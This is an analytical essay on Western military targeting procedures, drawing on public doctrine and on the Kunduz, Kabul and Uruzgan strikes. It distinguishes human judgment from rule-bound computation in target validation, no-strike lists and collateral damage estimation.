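# Human Judgment and Computation in Military Targeting Procedures

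## How a strike is planned, and how to tell judgment from computation

Targeting means choosing what an armed force will attack, choosing how to attack it, and checking the result. In Western armed forces it is mostly desk work. Staffs keep lists and databases, boards meet to approve entries, and many people work on a planned strike before an aircraft takes off. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* describes a US document from May 2016 with 230 pages of rules, standards and definitions for picking targets and making sure they are valid.

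Earlier bombing campaigns had no comparable procedure. Waldman and Paradis (2022) write in *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* that a century ago, planners used large maps that marked whole cities by population density, strategic value and how easily they would burn. Waldman and Paradis trace the change in the United States to the early 1990s, when the Cold War had ended, munitions had become precise enough for a commander to think about nearly every bomb, and military lawyers began taking part in routine targeting.

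The procedure that has developed since is the targeting cycle, a repeated sequence of setting objectives, finding and validating targets, approving strikes, and assessing the results. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divide it into the same six phases, with slightly different wording. The Pentagon has replaced the 2018 publication, but the six phases still appear in the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), which outlines a ten-day course for US and allied staff. The course includes one hour of lectures on the law of war and one on estimating harm to civilians.

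Software can now do a growing share of the steps in this sequence. Governments and campaigners respond by asking for a human in the loop, meaning that a strike cannot go ahead until a person approves it. How much that approval matters depends on what the person has left to decide, so we need to distinguish the steps where a person judges from those where a person only works out what a rule has already fixed.

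### One strike, from nomination to assessment

Suppose that intelligence analysts in a NATO task force suspect an enemy army of repairing its armoured vehicles in a warehouse at the edge of a town. The steps in this example come from the doctrine.

Before the analysts start, other people have already narrowed the choice of targets. The North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, approves broad sets of targets. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015), which follows an earlier edition of the doctrine, lists ground forces, electric power and transport among them. The task force commander then states objectives and issues guidance, and an annex to the operation plan names the commanders who may approve strikes. This power is called target engagement authority. If the orders allow, a commander who holds it may delegate it further after considering the kind of target, the risk and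 the expected harm to civilians.

The analysts open a folder on the warehouse. They record what it is, where it is, what goes on inside and why that matters to the enemy. Other intelligence staff check the quality of the evidence. US commanders may also ask the intelligence agencies to vet a target if they fear a mistake about its function, but the agencies' reply does not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that vetting serves to clarify the uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike".

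The next step is target validation, in which a board checks that a proposed target meets the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (orders specifying when, against whom and on whose authority force may be used). The commander or a delegate chairs the board, which includes operations, intelligence and legal staff. If the warehouse passes, it goes onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if the board attaches conditions, such as a limit on the time of day. If somebody establishes that the building is a clinic, it belongs on the no-strike list, a database of protected places that forces may not attack unless their status changes.

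Planners then work out which lawful means could put the repair shop out of action. A certified analyst estimates the danger to people living nearby, using the standard method, collateral damage estimation (CDE). NATO has no method of its own and uses the American one. Both NATO and American doctrine describe the result as an aid. NATO intends it "to aid and not replace the judgement of the commander", and the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out authorizing a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

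Staff now rank the warehouse against the other nominated targets. In the US version, they draw a cut line where they expect aircraft and munitions to run out. The commander approves the list, which in NATO amounts to a formal order to subordinate forces. A legal adviser advises the commander, but the commander carries the responsibility, and the staff must keep formal records of the decision and the advice. If a US staff expects more harm to civilians than the regional command's criteria allow, the strike goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

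The unit that receives the order plans the strike again in finer detail, including the daily movements of civilians around the building, and then a crew flies the mission. Roorda gives most weight to a decision made at this stage, which he calls the central decision, after which people can no longer influence the direct violent effects. A sniper makes it by pulling the trigger. For a missile that operators can redirect in flight, it comes after launch, and for a machine that searches an area for tanks on its own, it comes at launch. Whoever makes this decision must be convinced that the effects will stay within orders and the law, and must otherwise postpone or cancel the strike. For example, a crew might see families carrying mattresses into the warehouse, which nobody could have recorded in the folder beforehand.

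After the strike, intelligence staff assess the physical damage and whether the repairs have stopped. CDE analysts document the actual harm, and NATO's procedure includes a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties. The staff recommend another strike or take the warehouse off the list, and the findings inform the next round of guidance.

The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which typically needs at least 24 hours, according to Waldman and Paradis. Dynamic targeting, which strikes targets that nobody planned in advance, follows a shortened version, usually under time pressure. Strikes in self-defence can skip the cycle. In the US war against the Islamic State, self-defence strikes made up about 80 percent of sorties by late 2018, an Air Force officer told the New York Times. The Times also reported that a special operations unit bombed Syria's Tabqa Dam in 2017 even though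 it was on a no-strike list, and that this surprised the air operations centre in charge of the campaign. Waldman and Paradis conclude that evasion of the procedure was a greater problem than failure within it, and they propose automatically auditing every strike that bypasses it.

### Three legal duties and an imagined commander

Much of the paperwork exists to carry out three duties, whose main written source is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it, though US doctrine includes some of its language.

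Distinction means that an attacker must tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The warehouse qualifies while it serves as a repair shop, but may no longer qualify a week later, after the mechanics have moved out.

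An attacker must take precautions, which means doing what is feasible to verify a target and to avoid or minimize civilian harm. The attacker must use means and methods that limit this harm, warn people where circumstances permit, and call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. NATO explains "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, with the information reasonably available.

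The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty sets no ratio and provides no unit for comparing the military value of a repair shop with the lives of a family.

States disagree about what to do when a target's status is in doubt. The NATO doctrine presumes that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. In 2021 the United States entered a reservation denying that any such legal presumption existed. The Pentagon changed its position in 2023, when it updated its Law of War Manual to include a duty to presume civilian status unless the available information indicates a military objective (Lieber Institute, *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, 2023). *DoD's law of war about-face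 is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) objects that the change could endanger both groups. The presumption determines what an officer must conclude when there is too little information, but somebody must still decide how much information is enough, and the manual sets no fixed standard of proof.

Courts usually assess such decisions by asking what a "reasonable military commander", a competent officer in the same position with the same information, would have decided. The ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the wars in the former Yugoslavia, applied a similar test in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The judges asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Because the test concerns what could have been expected, a strike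 can be unlawful even if it happens to kill nobody, and lawful despite many deaths if nobody could reasonably have foreseen them. Carelessly overlooking available information is no defence, because the test assumes reasonable use of it.

The proportionality standard leaves so much open that two reasonable commanders can assess the same warehouse, with the same houses behind it, and disagree. In *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, Henderson examines what the standard entails and whether a commander must count "reverberating effects", harm that appears only in the long term.

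### Computation and four kinds of judgment

That possibility of disagreement gives a workable test. A step is computation if a rule fixes the output for any given inputs, whether a person, a printed table or a computer carries it out. If two competent people start from the same inputs and reach different outputs, at least one of them has made a mistake.

In START, a triage method for accidents with many casualties, the rescuer counts a patient's breaths and tags an adult who takes more than 30 a minute for immediate treatment. Once the rescuer has the count, applying this rule requires no judgment.

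Four kinds of step are different. One is classifying, which means deciding what a real thing counts as before a rule can be applied to it. A bank's credit formula may award points for regular income, but a clerk must first decide whether a freelance translator's uneven fees are regular. Deciding whether a building is a school is a step of this kind. So is deciding whether a radio call from an allied militia amounts to self-defence, which determines how much of the targeting cycle applies.

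Setting a value in advance also takes judgment. Somebody chose 30 breaths a minute as the triage cutoff, and a cutoff of 28 or 32 would send different patients to the front of the queue. The choice can draw on evidence, but it also reflects a view about which error is worse. The radius within which planners count civilians as endangered is such a value, and so is a casualty threshold, the estimated number of civilian casualties above which a strike needs higher approval.

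Weighing means comparing things that share no scale. A surgeon does this when asking whether an operation's likely benefit justifies its danger to a frail patient. Proportionality in targeting requires the same kind of comparison, between expected civilian harm and anticipated military advantage.

The last kind is departing from the procedure by stopping, waiting, or asking someone. A rescuer at a crash counts 36 breaths a minute, sees that the patient is a toddler, for whom that rate can be normal, and puts the adult card away, though the card has no instruction to do so. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow for this in the preface to their doctrine, which commanders are to follow unless, in their judgment, exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. The crew that turns back from the warehouse uses the same discretion.

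The Joint Targeting School's course has a similar division. Students must score at least 80 percent on the exams. In the practical exercises, where they nominate and rank targets, the instructors do not provide answers, and students must work together towards an informed decision.

The border between computation and judgment moves. Looking up a building on the no-strike list is computation, but someone had to classify the building to put it there, and noticing that the entry is out of date is also classification. Software moves the border further. A program trained to recognize buildings in aerial images labels each image by fixed arithmetic, which looks like computation. But the arithmetic determines only the label, and a building's legal status depends on what the building is. Somebody still has to decide whether to accept the label, or has already decided, perhaps without much thought,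 that everyone will.

### Present, with nothing to decide

Roorda's chapter on autonomous weapons shows why it matters to separate judgment from computation. Roorda argues that such weapons stay under human control because people set the goals, develop the targets, choose the weapon and make the central decision, and that anyone who disagrees must have a very narrow idea of the loop. This is persuasive as far as those people classify, weigh, or feel free to stop. It is much weaker for an officer who compares a casualty estimate with a threshold and looks up in a table which commander must sign, because a spreadsheet would give the same result even though the officer is in the loop.

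The commander who then signs may or may not be in a better position. Under the NATO doctrine, a strike within the approved level of harm still needs a decision on whether the harm is excessive for that particular target. A commander who makes that decision will sometimes refuse a strike within the approved level. If that never happens over hundreds of strikes, signing has probably become a step in the computation, even though the doctrine requires a separate decision.

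Computation is not the inferior part of the process. Waldman and Paradis, who call the US approach a "humanitarian math problem", argue with good reason that a fixed method is predictable, helps commanders think more clearly under pressure, and is better than ad hoc intuition about proportionality. A person who judges every step afresh will also judge some of them badly when tired.

The judgment built into a fixed method is hard to see from outside. The US system reportedly aims to keep the risk of collateral damage below 10 percent, and below 1 percent for critical infrastructure. Someone decided that this much risk was tolerable. The analyst who estimates the danger to the houses behind the warehouse applies the 10 percent limit but did not choose it, and the commander sees a result that already includes it. If the limit is wrong for this town, a review of the strike would not find an error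 by either of them.

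## Identifying and validating a target: Kunduz 2015 and Kabul 2021

Before an analyst can apply a 10 percent limit to the houses behind the warehouse, somebody must decide that the warehouse is a repair shop. The US military has detailed rules for making that decision, and for recording that a building is a hospital or a school that forces must leave alone. US forces killed civilians because they mistook a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and an aid worker's car in Kabul in 2021 for military targets.

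### From a nomination to a validated target

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), the 230-page document that Popular Science reported on, sets out the rules for targets. Any command, service or agency may nominate a target. Targeting staff then compile a folder on it, and an independent reviewer checks whether the folder meets the standard. A folder that falls short goes back to the nominator with an explanation.

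The next step is vetting, normally by four intelligence agencies: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery. They check nine things: the target's name, its location, its function, its description, what it does for the enemy, how much it matters to the larger system it belongs to, its critical parts, the effect an attack should have on that system, and the sources for this information.

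Each agency then votes to concur, concur with comments, disagree with reasons, or abstain because it has no intelligence of its own on the target. The vote covers only whether the folder describes the target correctly. The command considers concerns about whether a strike would be unwise later, at validation. If an agency does not reply, the staff must record that it did not answer, not that it abstained, and tell the commander or the officer who validates the target.

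Agencies normally have ten working days to answer for a batch of about twenty targets. A command can demand answers within 48 hours if it explains why, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not accept the phrase "operational necessity" as an explanation.

The commander's delegate at the validation board, usually a general or admiral, decides after hearing a legal adviser's recommendation. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing for military lawyers, lists the questions for each stage. Reviewers ask whether the target is developed, intelligence staff ask whether the evidence supports it, and those who review effects and law ask whether striking it would further the commander's objectives. Popular Science quotes a harder question from the 2016 document, about how the adversary will probably react to losing the target.

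Validation happens twice, once when a target goes onto a list for planning and again just before the command strikes it, because the surroundings may have changed. Commands also limit how old the intelligence on a target may be. If the intelligence passes that limit, the staff take the target off the list, and it should go through vetting and validation again before it returns.

Some of these checks are lookups that a clerk or a program can do, such as whether a folder has all its parts, whether four votes have arrived and whether the intelligence is too old. Others require classifying a building by what it is for, how much it matters and whether it contributes to the enemy's military action, and the last two also involve some weighing. Every facility in the database has a five-digit function code, such as 43410 for a hospital or 49730 for a home. An analyst uses judgment to choose the code,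 but it then appears as a fact in every list, map and program.

A weakness of vetting is that commanders can skip it. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff strongly advised against doing so. Their 2018 doctrine leaves the request to the commander, on the grounds that the agencies cannot handle every target. This is a reasonable way to ration scarce analysts, but it means someone has to suspect a mistake before anyone looks for one, and a confident misreading of a building will not look like a high-risk case.

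### How a place gets onto the no-strike list, and off it

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out a separate procedure for the no-strike list. The commander responsible for a region approves the list for each country there and should appoint one coordinator to run it. The DIA maintains most of the underlying data. One of its divisions covers schools, embassies and religious sites, and its medical intelligence centre covers hospitals.

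Staff make a rough first list by searching the target database for the codes of protected functions. They then add nominations from military units, allies and other government departments, and interested parties may also send information by phone, fax or e-mail, or bring it in person. A good nomination gives the site's name, its coordinates and how accurate they are, its outline, the number of people there and their working hours. DIA's analysts check that the function code is right and look for errors such as two names for one building. If a place is in danger, the command can list it before anyone has verified it. This is sensible, since wrongly protecting an empty building usually does less harm than bombing a clinic.

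Without a target list or search area to guide them, analysts start with the national capital, then cover regional capitals, then other cities in order of size. Places with fewer than 20,000 people come last, so analysts may not know about a village clinic unless someone has reported it.

The list sorts protected facilities into two categories by how sensitive they are:

- **Category I** covers medical facilities, schools, religious and cultural sites, embassies, the premises of international and non-governmental organisations, refugee camps, prisons and prisoner-of-war camps, dams whose failure would flood civilians, plants that could release toxic substances, and facilities that support human space flight.
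- **Category II** covers homes and hotels, meeting places such as stadiums and markets, public utilities and services, and food stores.

Most of Category I belongs to the core set of codes that every command must use to build its list. Homes are not in that set, but a command can add them. The 2009 Joint Staff briefing also counted buildings of unknown function in Category II, which treated them as civilian and protected them by default. The 2015 tables have no such entry, so the status of an unidentified building is left to whoever is looking at it.

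A protected place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, for instance by storing weapons in a school. The commander decides what the place is now mainly used for. Staff then add a "hostile" function code beside the original in its record, move it from the no-strike list to a target list, and note the date and reason. Only the regional commander, a designated representative or a higher authority may make this change. Under the Geneva Conventions, a hospital loses its protection only after it has also ignored a warning from the attacker. If a place shows no sign of returning to its old function after 12 months, staff should work towards deleting the protected record, leaving only the military target in the database.

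Forces can skip this paperwork when intelligence confirms military use and the strike cannot wait, or when troops are taking fire from the site. Both exceptions depend on a fact that someone has to establish quickly.

The rules require checking the latest list before every attack, including attacks on unplanned targets. Classification happens when someone chooses a building's code, notices a change in its use, or decides whether fire is coming from it.

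### Kunduz: the list was there

On 3 October 2015 a US gunship fired on a trauma hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, that belonged to Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). The attack killed 42 people, including 14 MSF staff, according to Doctors Without Borders (2016). The Taliban had recently taken the city, and Afghan forces working with a US Special Forces team had asked for a strike on the local headquarters of the Afghan intelligence service, which Taliban fighters were occupying.

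The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the gunship crew did not have the list with them. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that, according to the investigation, the gunship left 69 minutes ahead of schedule because the mission was urgent, and the crew had not prepared adequately. One of the gunship's main communications systems failed on the way, which cut the crew off from updates from several headquarters.

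In November 2015, General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, told reporters what happened next. The crew believed that somebody had fired a missile at them and moved to an orbit about eight miles away, where the targeting system was less accurate. The Afghans had supplied the right coordinates, but when the crew entered them, the system pointed to an open field more than 300 metres from the intended building. The crew had been told from the ground to expect a large building near a field, so they looked nearby for a match and settled on the hospital.

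Later the aircraft returned to its original orbit, and the system now pointed to the correct building. The crew still relied on the description, although they had seen no hostile activity at the hospital. About a minute before opening fire, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram air base. Staff there had the no-strike list, but nobody noticed that the coordinates matched an entry. The staff believed that the troops on the ground needed immediate protection, and they could not see the building because they had no video from the aircraft. The gunship began firing at 2:08 in the morning. MSF reached an officer at Bagram by phone at 2:20, but the headquarters and the commander on the ground did not understand the mistake until 2:37, after the firing had stopped.

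Somebody could have consulted the list at two points, on the aircraft and at Bagram, and both checks were simple lookups. A program that compared all incoming coordinates with the list would probably have raised an alarm at Bagram, which is a fair argument for automating the step. It would not have helped on the aircraft, where the crew had no list. An alarm also would not necessarily prevent an attack if the people who receive it think that troops are under fire from the building, because the rules then allow an attack on a listed place. In Kunduz that belief would have been false. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) reports that General Joseph Votel, who headed US Central Command, said that no gunfire had come from the hospital and that US forces thought they were attacking a target some 400 metres away.

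The crew instead relied on their judgment that the building matched the ground team's description. They had evidence against a match, the strongest being the corrected coordinates. A verbal description that fits several buildings in a city is weak evidence, but the crew gave it more weight than the coordinates, which had become reliable again.

The investigators blamed "human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures" (quoted in Texas Public Radio, 2016). The military disciplined 16 people, including a two-star general, but sent nobody to a court-martial, according to the newspaper Dawn. The investigators declined to call the strike a war crime because the term usually applies to intentional acts. MSF disagreed. The investigators' test is narrower than the ICTY's in the Galić case, where the judges held that a reckless attack on civilians could count as wilful. The lack of intent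 to hit a hospital does not settle whether the crew and the headquarters were reckless or only careless, which depends on how they handled their doubts.

### Kabul: eight hours of watching

The target in Kabul was a car, so there was no entry on a no-strike list to check. On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of the Islamic State killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport during the evacuation. Commanders expected another attack, and intelligence reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August a strike cell, a small team that controls drones and decides on attacks, followed such a car for about eight hours and then fired a missile at it in the courtyard of a family home. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation.

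No-strike lists do not include cars, and a private house would be listed only if the command had added it. The strike therefore depended entirely on positive identification, which the strike cell based on a series of observations. The table shows how the cell interpreted them and what US officials and New York Times reporters later established.

| What the strike cell saw | How it read this | The likely explanation |
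|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla near a building that intelligence linked to the Islamic State | The car from the warning | A common kind of car, on an aid worker's errands |
| Somebody handing over a bag | A bag like the one in the airport bombing | A computer bag |
| Men loading containers into the car | Explosives | Water for the driver's household |
| Several stops across the city | Preparations for an attack | A working day, with colleagues to collect and drop off |
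| A large flash after the missile hit | Proof that there had been explosives in the car | Probably a gas or fuel tank |

None of these readings was absurd, but the team was wrong to treat each one as new confirmation. An observation supports a suspicion only if it is more likely when the suspicion is true than when it is false, and an innocent driver in Kabul would quite often carry water, stop at several addresses and hand someone a bag. Eight hours of surveillance produced many such observations but few that could have distinguished a bomber from an aid worker. The length of the surveillance probably made the team more confident than the evidence justified.

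Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, presented his review in November 2021. He concluded that execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns had led to the deaths, and that nobody had broken the law, including the law of war. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Said reported that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, but that a viewer would have had to be looking for one to notice. He recommended better information sharing, a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike, and procedures to counter confirmation bias in strike cells, including assigning people to challenge the team's interpretation. In December the Pentagon announced that it would punish no one.

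That outcome follows from the legal test. If a reasonable officer with the same information could have believed that the car carried a bomb, the strike was a mistake and not a violation. But the strike cell had produced much of this information itself by interpreting the video. A reviewer who accepts those interpretations will tend to find the decision reasonable, so a review is more useful if it examines whether somebody should have challenged them earlier.

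### A person at the trigger

The Kabul strike had a precedent in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. On 21 February 2010, a Predator drone followed two vehicles there, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours. A US Special Forces team on the ground had intelligence that an attack was coming, and the drone's crew took the vehicles for the enemy. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and moved away until they were about 12 kilometres from the team. Analysts interpreting the video at another location told the drone crew that there were children. The crew described the vehicles to the team in more threatening terms, and the report of children never reached the team. Helicopters attacked and caused 23 civilian casualties.

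Larry Lewis tells this story in a report for CNA (2018), a research organisation that has long analysed US military operations. He wrote it for the United Nations debate on autonomous weapons, where many participants want a person to make the final decision to fire. Lewis doubts that this would protect civilians much, because the people who made that decision in Afghanistan were often wrong about whom they were shooting at. Misidentification, or mistaking civilians for combatants, accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused there. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In 2010, a sniper mistook a farmer holding an object for a fighter.

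Lewis gives no years for the figure of one half. The military studies he cites around it date from 2010 to 2014, so it probably describes the first decade or so of the war better than the last years. It covers only strikes that killed or injured civilians, and leaves out cases in which a pilot or a sniper looked again and held fire, because those produced no casualties to count. The figure therefore shows that a person at the trigger does not always prevent civilian casualties, but it cannot show how much worse things would have been without one.

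Lewis would rather spread human control across the whole targeting cycle, and he supports this with two findings from Afghanistan. First, from 2009, the NATO-led force there moved more of the work to the planning stage. For example, units worked out in advance what normal civilian life in an area looked like, so that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Civilian casualties from the force's operations fell over time, with no apparent harm to the missions. Second, in the period Lewis studied, the rate of incidents with civilian casualties was ten times higher for armed drones than for crewed aircraft, despite the drones' good cameras and precise weapons. Lewis blames a complicated chain of command and poor exchange of information, and he thinks faith in the technology led units to adopt weak procedures.

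This is a strong case against relying on the last person in the chain, but more procedure earlier on would not necessarily have been enough in the strikes described here. At Kunduz the procedure existed, and the headquarters had both the no-strike list and the coordinates. In Uruzgan, trained analysts placed in the process to catch errors did catch one, but the people who received their report did not treat it as a reason to stop. In each case, somebody had to doubt an identification that everyone else had accepted, and then get others to act on that doubt. The people firing the weapons sometimes manage this. In Uruzgan the helicopter pilots noticed brightly coloured clothes, typical of Afghan women, stopped the attack and reported that they might have hit civilians, though by then they had already fired.

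Procedure can make doubt easier to act on. The analysts in Uruzgan had no direct line to the team on the ground, and giving them one would have been a simple change. Said's proposal to have people challenge the strike cell is a similar measure. Such measures help only if the challenger has enough time and standing to delay a strike. Otherwise the challenge becomes a formality, like the approval of a commander who never refuses a strike.

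### How certain is certain enough?

This leaves open how much doubt should stop a strike. The Joint Staff defined positive identification in 2009 as "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that the law of war sets no fixed level of certainty, so the word "positive" is misleading because it suggests a fixed and rather high bar. Britain told the other parties to Additional Protocol I that the presumption of civilian status applies only when there is "substantial doubt" and does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. Governments can also set a stricter standard as policy. In 2013 the United States required "near certainty" about both the target and the absence of civilian casualties for counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones.

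Legal scholars have proposed more definite standards than "reasonable". Geoffrey Corn borrows the levels of proof that American courts use for police searches and trials. An attacker would need only reasonable suspicion for ordinary enemy soldiers and equipment, more for a normally civilian building, and more again for a civilian suspected of taking part in the fighting. Adil Haque requires at least reasonable belief, meaning that the evidence that a target is lawful must clearly outweigh the evidence that it is not. The strength of evidence he requires rises quickly as the target becomes less important, because he thinks killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop a dangerous one.

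Schmitt and Schauss, who are both military lawyers by profession or long association, prefer a balance without fixed levels. An attack on an uncertain target is lawful if

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it.

The probability of achieving the effect has three factors: the chance that the identification is right, the chance that the strike kills or destroys the target, and how closely that result is linked to the effect the commander wants. The probability of unintended harm is the chance that the identification is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the strike kills or destroys what it hits. The paper's main conclusion is that the more valuable a target is, the more doubt an attacker may accept.

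They warn against treating this as a calculation, and nobody could supply exact numbers, but made-up numbers can still show how the rule behaves. For a strike on a person, the chance of killing is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Let V be the value of the effect, H the value of the harm, and P the chance of a correct identification. If killing the right person would certainly produce the effect, the condition is V × P > H × (1 − P), so P must exceed H ÷ (V + H). If the effect and the harm have equal value, the attacker needs to be more than 50 percent sure. If the target is a minor fighter, worth a quarter of the harm, the attacker needs to be more than 80 percent sure. If the target is worth nine times the harm, anything above 10 percent is enough.

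The last result is hard to accept, since it would permit an attack on somebody who is very probably a civilian. Schmitt and Schauss recognise a lower limit, because an attacker may not act on mere speculation, but they do not say where it lies. Haque's minimum seems the better rule. It forbids such an attack, because the evidence has to favour a lawful target before the target's value matters. Schmitt and Schauss reply that Haque brings moral philosophy into the law, and that states treat the certainty required as a matter of context. States do say this, but the certainty required could still vary a good deal with context above a minimum of better than even odds.

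The Kabul strike shows a further problem with any standard of certainty that relaxes as the stakes rise. The officers believed the car might carry a bomb meant for a crowded airport, so stopping it had enormous value and such a standard would have allowed a strike despite a lot of doubt. But they judged both the stakes and their own certainty from the same warning and the same video. As they became more convinced that they were watching a bomber, they had more reason to accept uncertainty and noticed less of it. Even a standard of near certainty would probably have stopped the strike only if someone in the cell had been less sure than the others and able to hold up the launch.

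## The US method for estimating civilian casualties

After a command has accepted that the warehouse is a repair shop, analysts have to estimate who else the strike would hurt. The method they use, collateral damage estimation, is set out in a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, CJCSI 3160.01, which replaced a 2007 manual in February 2009. The Joint Chiefs revised the instruction in 2012 and again in December 2015. The 2015 revision, version B, is the most recent one the public can read. Version C is classified, and the Pentagon has not published version D, from May 2021.

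Version D is out of date. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026), which sets out the training for the analysts who make these estimates, cites a version E dated 31 July 2024 and refers readers to a website for military and government users. The method's structure seems much the same, though the numbers in the tables may well have changed. Students still work through five levels, with almost the same names as in 2015, and fill in a casualty worksheet.

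### Five questions

The Joint Chiefs of Staff reduce the method to five questions, which somebody must answer before any attack:

1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected places or hazards such as toxic chemicals within reach of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or a different way of attacking spare them and still achieve the purpose?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties is the attack likely to cause?
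5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

The analyst who makes the estimate confirms that somebody has positively identified the target, and stops if nobody has. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the method's first question to make clear that identification is not primarily the analyst's job. A footnote to that question attributes most incidents of collateral damage, based on experience in operations, to misidentified targets. The rest of the method cannot catch that error, so even a flawless estimate for the Kabul strike would have left out Zemari Ahmadi, a civilian, because he was the target.

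The first half of the fifth question requires the commander to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, while the second requires only looking up a number in the rules of engagement. In their appendix on casualty analysis, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the casualty estimate answers the fourth and fifth questions, but they quote only the second half of the fifth. They repeat the proportionality rule a few lines later, so the commander must still weigh harm against advantage. But the shortened question makes it easy to assume that the number alone determines whether the harm is excessive.

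### Five levels

The analyst works through as many as five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst looks up a distance in a table and measures it outwards from the target to mark the collateral hazard area, where the risk to civilians or buildings is unacceptable under the method. The distance combines the reach of the weapon's effects with an allowance for error in locating and hitting the target, and the specialists who build the tables round it up.

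If nothing protected lies inside the hazard area, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, where more specific assumptions about the attack usually make the area smaller. The strike must then keep to those assumptions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff point out that each added restriction can raise the risk to the mission and the attacker's forces.

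- **Level 1** asks whether the target is properly identified and approved, whether civilians also use it, whether an attack could release something dangerous, and whether anything protected is nearby. The distance covers almost every conventional weapon in the US inventory, so a low estimate here leaves the commander without restrictions from the method.
- **Level 2** asks whether the surroundings are clear if planners limit themselves to a narrower class of weapons.
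- **Level 3** asks the same for the particular weapon they have in mind.
- **Level 4** adds restrictions meant to contain the weapon's effects. It also changes the measure of danger, from wounds to people outdoors to damage to nearby buildings.
- **Level 5** applies when civilians remain at risk after all this. The analyst now estimates the number of casualties.

Some targets need a level 5 analysis regardless of the distances. These are dual-use targets, such as a power station that supplies both an army and a town; targets where the enemy holds civilians as human shields; and targets where the attack could cause a toxic cloud or a flood that planners cannot prevent. Once a target reaches level 5, it stays there even if the predicted number of casualties is small.

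At the first four levels, "low" means that nothing protected lies inside the hazard area, but at level 5 it means that the casualty estimate does not exceed the threshold in the rules of engagement. If the threshold is 15, an estimate of 15 casualties is low. Only an estimate above the threshold can end the analysis as high, and the strike then goes to a special review unless the orders have already delegated the approval. A commander who hears "low" without the level could badly misunderstand the risk, although the usual report includes the level, as in "5 Low".

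### Level 1 as the hardest level

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call level 1 "the most important and complex step" in the method. At this level, people decide what the objects in the image are. The later levels use finer measurements and more tables, but they all depend on those decisions.

The analyst first needs recent imagery, which should be no more than 90 days old at the time of the strike. The force commander may extend this limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign that the surroundings have changed. If the analyst has only older images at the time of the estimate, the commander must be told about the added risk. Imagery that meets the 90-day rule can still miss recent changes, such as a family that fled to an empty house a month before the strike.

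The analyst then looks for protected places in the hazard area, including any that are missing from the no-strike list. The analyst considers even small buildings and excludes only clearly uninhabitable structures, such as animal pens and buildings without a roof. If time permits, a trained imagery analyst should decide whether a building is habitable and what it is used for. Even the exclusion of roofless buildings requires a close look, because people in a bombed town may well be living in one under a tarpaulin.

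Human shields are harder to classify. People the enemy has forced or tricked into staying at a target count as civilians in the estimate. People who deliberately place themselves there to obstruct an attack do not, because US policy treats them as taking part in the fighting. If nobody knows why they are there, the analyst must count them. The estimate can therefore include everyone in the crowd at the warehouse gate or no one, depending on what officers conclude about the crowd's motives from watching it.

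The Joint Targeting School's five-day course spends one hour of lectures on level 1 and three hours on level 5. Other lessons, including an hour on the no-strike list, and the twelve hours of exercises also cover some of the skill that level 1 requires, but the course mainly trains students to apply the method. Anyone who fails the practical or the written exam must take the whole course again. Schools in Australia, Canada, France and the Netherlands teach the same material, as does a NATO centre in Britain.

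### The risk that the tables allow

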